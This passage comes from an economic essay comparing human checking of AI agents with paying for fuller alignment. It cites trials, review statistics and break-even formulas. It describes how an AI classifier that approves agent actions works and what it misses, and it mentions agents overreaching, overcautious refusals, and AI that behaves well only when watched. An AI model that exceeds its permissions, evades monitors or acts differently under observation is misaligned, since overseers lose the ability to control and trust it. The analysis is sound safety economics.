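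Without review, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert and cost 1/474 as much. It cost about 76 cents per task, while the expert's review cost $86. Companies have a strong incentive to drop the review, because doing so removes nearly all of the remaining cost on tasks the model gets right.

Newer models do better. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 update of *GDPval*, the top model matched or beat the experts in roughly 74% of comparisons. If experts still needed 404 minutes to do the work and 109 to review the model's, a single attempt by the model would make them about 1.9 times as fast, and repeated attempts about 2.7 times.

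These estimates may be too low for some firms. They include the time spent reviewing the AI's work but not the human expert's, although many firms check everyone's work. If a colleague would also spend 109 minutes reviewing the expert's version, the cap rises from 3.7 to about 4.7. Graders also rated many of GPT-5's losing attempts as acceptable but weaker than the human version, and an expert could probably improve those without starting again.

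These values of *p* may be too high for firms with strict standards, because *p* depends on who judges the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models available in late 2026.

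It is better to time experts as they use AI than to calculate how long they should take. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) did this for the same 220 tasks in *Joules-to-GDP*, counting the time experts spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI took about 23% less time than experts without it, which makes them 1.3 times as fast.

Some of the remaining time seems to have improved the work. GLM 5.2, a model working alone, matched the assisted experts only about half as often as it matched the unassisted ones. When it matched the assisted experts, it finished in about 84% less time. An AI judge made these comparisons and agreed with human experts on only 23 of the 32 they also judged, so the quality gap is less certain than the time saving.

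### Trials with programmers

Programmers are the best-studied users of AI agents, and the early results were poor. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes a METR trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on mature projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. In the model's terms, prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than the AI's code saved.

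METR started a second trial that August with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less, according to METR (2026). Both results are compatible with no effect, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

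METR thinks the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for quick, less important extra work, such as making an interactive display of their data. Even the lower figures may be inflated, because participants in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on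 their time by about 40 percentage points.

### When reviewers can't keep up

A company can also respond to the burden of checking by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured by the number of code changes each engineer completed, which nearly doubled in ten months.

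The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also commented less often. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

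The company did not reverse changes more often than before, which suggests that less human review caused no sudden drop in quality. He and his colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and outages. But *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes a much larger data set from the analytics company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than productivity. The two sources differ on quality, but the burden on reviewers grew in both.

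Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the same pressure across the economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result depends on different things:

*cost to verify = w × t / S*

Here *t* is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, *S* is the reviewer's experience, and *w* is her wage, which rises with experience. A programmer may learn of an error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Experience helps because an expert can often judge a result before the outcome is known. But if a reviewer with twice the experience earns three times the wage, her check costs 50% more.

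Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage but that cost more to verify than a firm is willing to pay. Firms gain by using AI for these tasks without checking its work, and part of any harm falls on other people. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks join this group.

This argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how fast the group is growing. It counts any check that software can do, such as an automated test, as ordinary work whose cost falls with everything else. So the prediction applies only to judgments that nobody has automated, and people may automate many more of them.

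### Which actions are worth checking

Firms can save far more time by checking only selected calls than by checking every call faster. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and 0.8% of them are irreversible, the share in Anthropic's sample. If each check takes 30 seconds, an employee needs about 83 hours to approve every call but only 40 minutes to approve the 80 irreversible ones.

She saves less time if the software can't reliably identify the 80 irreversible calls. If it misses one in ten of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other calls, she gets 270 requests, which take two and a quarter hours to review, and eight irreversible calls go ahead without her seeing them.

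Irreversibility alone is a crude test, since an irreversible action may be trivial. A better rule is that a check pays when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

*cost of check < chance of a mistake × chance of catching it × harm if it goes ahead*

Suppose one in 1,000 of the architecture firm's deletions is a mistake that would cost $5,000, and the employee would catch 60% of those mistakes. Each check prevents $3 of harm on average. At a wage of $60 an hour, a 30-second check costs 50 cents, so it is well worth making.

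With the holding folder, restoring a mistakenly deleted file costs about $5 of someone's time. There might be a 2% chance that nobody notices the mistake within ninety days, which adds $100 to the average loss. A mistaken deletion then costs about $105 instead of $5,000, so a check prevents only about six cents of harm on average. The firm should stop checking deletions and spend the time on outgoing emails, which have no holding folder. It should resume checking deletions if the chance of nobody noticing rises above about one in six.

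The same rule can justify expensive reviews. Graders judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts in *GDPval*, or less than 2% of all its attempts, to be catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis. If an expert's $86 review would catch 60% of these mistakes, it pays for itself once such a mistake costs more than about $8,000. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of these mistakes out of their savings estimates, so a hospital shouldn't rely on the headline figures.

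The rule gives little guidance on the very rare disasters that worried Wentworth, because nobody can tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a trillion chance for a new AI system. If a mistake would do $10 billion of harm, the check is worth $6 at the first probability and less than a cent at the second.

Anthropic's coding agent already applies a rough version of selective checking. In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, since version control can restore them. An automated reviewer examines most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

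People can also approve a plan once instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which Claude Code lists everything it intends to do, and the user edits and approves the plan before work begins. This turns dozens of checks into one and lets the user focus on the strategy. But it works badly if the plan rests on a false belief, such as a plan to delete several empty folders when one of them actually contains family photos.

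### A cheaper reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approval with an AI classifier. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of the approval requests they see. They therefore spend most of their reviewing time on actions they allow. This doesn't show that they are careless, because most of those actions are probably harmless.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first decides whether to allow each action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding. This slower stage runs only on flagged actions, which limits the added computation and delay.

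Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

An invented example shows what a user gives up. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are overreach.

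| Reviewer | Time spent by a person | Overreach that goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A careful person who catches 95% | 28 hours | 1 |
| A less careful person who catches 60% | 28 hours | 8 |
| The classifier, which catches 83% | Very little | 3.4 |

The times assume ten seconds per action. Replacing the careful person with the classifier saves about $1,700 at $60 an hour but lets through 2.4 more cases of overreach. That is worthwhile if each case does less than about $700 of harm on average, but it is a terrible trade if the agent has access to a company's only copy of its customer records. The classifier is cheaper and safer than the less careful person.

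Anthropic similarly recommends auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off approval altogether, and for work where the extra safety of manual approval isn't worth the effort. It doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful review of critical systems.

Mistaken blocks cause little disruption because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

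In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared history. The classifier then has to decide whether "clean up" covered that. This is a much smaller form of the translation problem. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

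The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Hiding the explanations doesn't help if both models, which come from Anthropic, misunderstand a request in the same way. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence for this reason. A company could test for shared blind spots by having people review a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed.

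### Paying once or paying every time

A firm pays for human checking every time an agent acts, while fuller alignment is mostly a fixed cost. A developer can pay for the research and training once and spread the expense over every use of the model.

Let *F* be the cost of achieving fuller alignment, *c* the average cost of checking per action now, and *c′* the average cost of the checks that people would still make afterwards. Over *N* actions, checking costs *cN*, while fuller alignment costs *F + c′N*. The two are equal when:

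*N = F / (c − c′)*

Suppose people check every action at a cost of 50 cents each, and fuller alignment, at a cost of $100 million, would let them check only one in 50. Checking would then cost an average of one cent per action, so fuller alignment would pay for itself after about 204 million actions. If a developer's customers run agents that take a million actions a day, that would take less than seven months.

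But this compares fuller alignment with the most wasteful kind of checking. If people already check only the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, they spend an average of 0.4 cents per action. Even if fuller alignment removed every check, it would take 25 billion actions to recover its cost. That is about 68 years at a million actions a day, or 25 days at a billion. With selective checking, the case for Shah's approach is therefore strong while agents are fairly rare, but much weaker once they are widespread.

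The formula leaves out the harm from mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose these mistakes cost two cents per action on average, and fuller alignment would halve that cost. The saving would then rise from 0.4 cents to 1.4 cents per action, and the break-even point would fall from 25 billion actions to about seven billion. In this example, preventing the mistakes that reviewers miss is worth more than all the time spent on review.

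Fuller alignment may also be less of a one-off cost than the formula implies. If a developer replaces its model every six months and has to repeat the work, it must recover the cost within six months. In the first example, it would fall slightly short. Catalini and colleagues go further and treat alignment as continuous maintenance, which would make part of *F* an annual cost. They expect an agent's behaviour to drift from what people want as it takes on more work that nobody can verify.

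The two costs also fall on different people. The architecture firm pays its own employee to check the agent, but it could never afford to align a model. The developer could afford to, but it gets its money back only if customers will pay more for an agent that needs less checking. If customers can't tell which agents need less checking, the developer may spend too little on alignment, even when the total savings would easily cover the cost.

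### Alignment taxes in current systems

A safer model might also cost more per use, for example because it asks more questions or refuses more requests. This part of the alignment tax reduces the saving per action. If checks now cost 0.4 cents per action, a safer model that adds 0.5 cents to every action will never pay for itself through cheaper checking alone.

In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of overreach but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut the mistaken blocks to 0.4% and raised the misses to 17%. Using the fast filter alone would therefore catch about another tenth of the overreach, but would mistakenly block about 810 more of every 10,000 harmless actions. Another version, which saw the agent's actions but not the user's messages, missed even less overreach. Anthropic rejected it because it blocked things that users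 had plainly asked for.

Training a model to be cautious has a similar drawback. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. Anthropic attributes Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks to this training. Each question takes some of the user's time, and Anthropic acknowledges that an agent that asks about everything loses most of its usefulness. Anthropic has not published how many of the questions were unnecessary.

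Safety measures don't always reduce performance. Google DeepMind's MONA training produced better code than ordinary training, although it may rule out some brilliant strategies.

Fuller alignment could cost less per use than any of these safeguards, because an AI that understood its users better would produce acceptable work more often. If the agent that writes door schedules went from 80% right to 95%, the employee would save nine minutes on each schedule. Much of the work developers do to make their products more useful also addresses the translation problem, and customers already pay for that work.

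### How checking and alignment support each other

Fuller alignment removes the need to check routine actions. If the agent's rate of mistaken deletions falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a check that used to prevent $3 of harm on average now prevents only 30 cents. The check still costs 50 cents, so the firm should drop it.

The firm may then trust the agent with more important work. If the agent starts handling contracts where a mistake would cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, the check is worth $3 again. So better alignment may shift human checking to higher-stakes decisions without reducing the total amount.

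Better alignment also makes each check more effective. An agent that knows when it is unsure can ask about the three doubtful files and not the other 597. An agent that reports its failures honestly saves the reviewer from looking for them. Both reduce *R*, which matters more than improving *p* further once the agent gets most of its work right.

Checking also helps with alignment. Anthropic collected its 52 cases of overreach from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. If those people hadn't been looking, the company would have had fewer real examples to test its classifier on. A firm that stops all human review saves money now but loses its best source of information about what its agents get wrong.

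For this reason, developers don't face a simple choice between double-checking and fuller alignment. Shah's argument is about which to work on next, and a year spent improving checks may also show developers what fuller alignment needs to fix. But that work might do little for alignment if the checks catch only obvious errors and developers patch each one without looking for its cause.

### A price nobody knows

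The break-even calculation treats fuller alignment as something a developer can buy for $100 million, but no one knows how to achieve it at any price. Developers can only pay for research, which may fail.

If a $100 million programme had a 10% chance of success, it would need ten times as many actions to be worthwhile on average, or about two billion in the first example. This adjustment works only if someone can estimate the chance of success. If progress stalls, as Wentworth thought likely, doubling the spending would not double that chance.

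A developer also has to know whether its model is aligned. If it wrongly believes so and tells customers to stop checking, they save time but miss every mistake that checking would have caught. The loss could be much larger than the money spent on alignment research.

Fuller alignment therefore also requires a long period of checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in a million is seriously harmful, reviewers would have to examine about three million typical actions and find no harmful ones. At 50 cents each, the reviews would cost $1.5 million, which is small compared with $100 million. If reviewers catch only 60% of harmful actions, they would have to examine about five million. If the AI behaves well only when it expects someone to check, no number of clean results would be enough.
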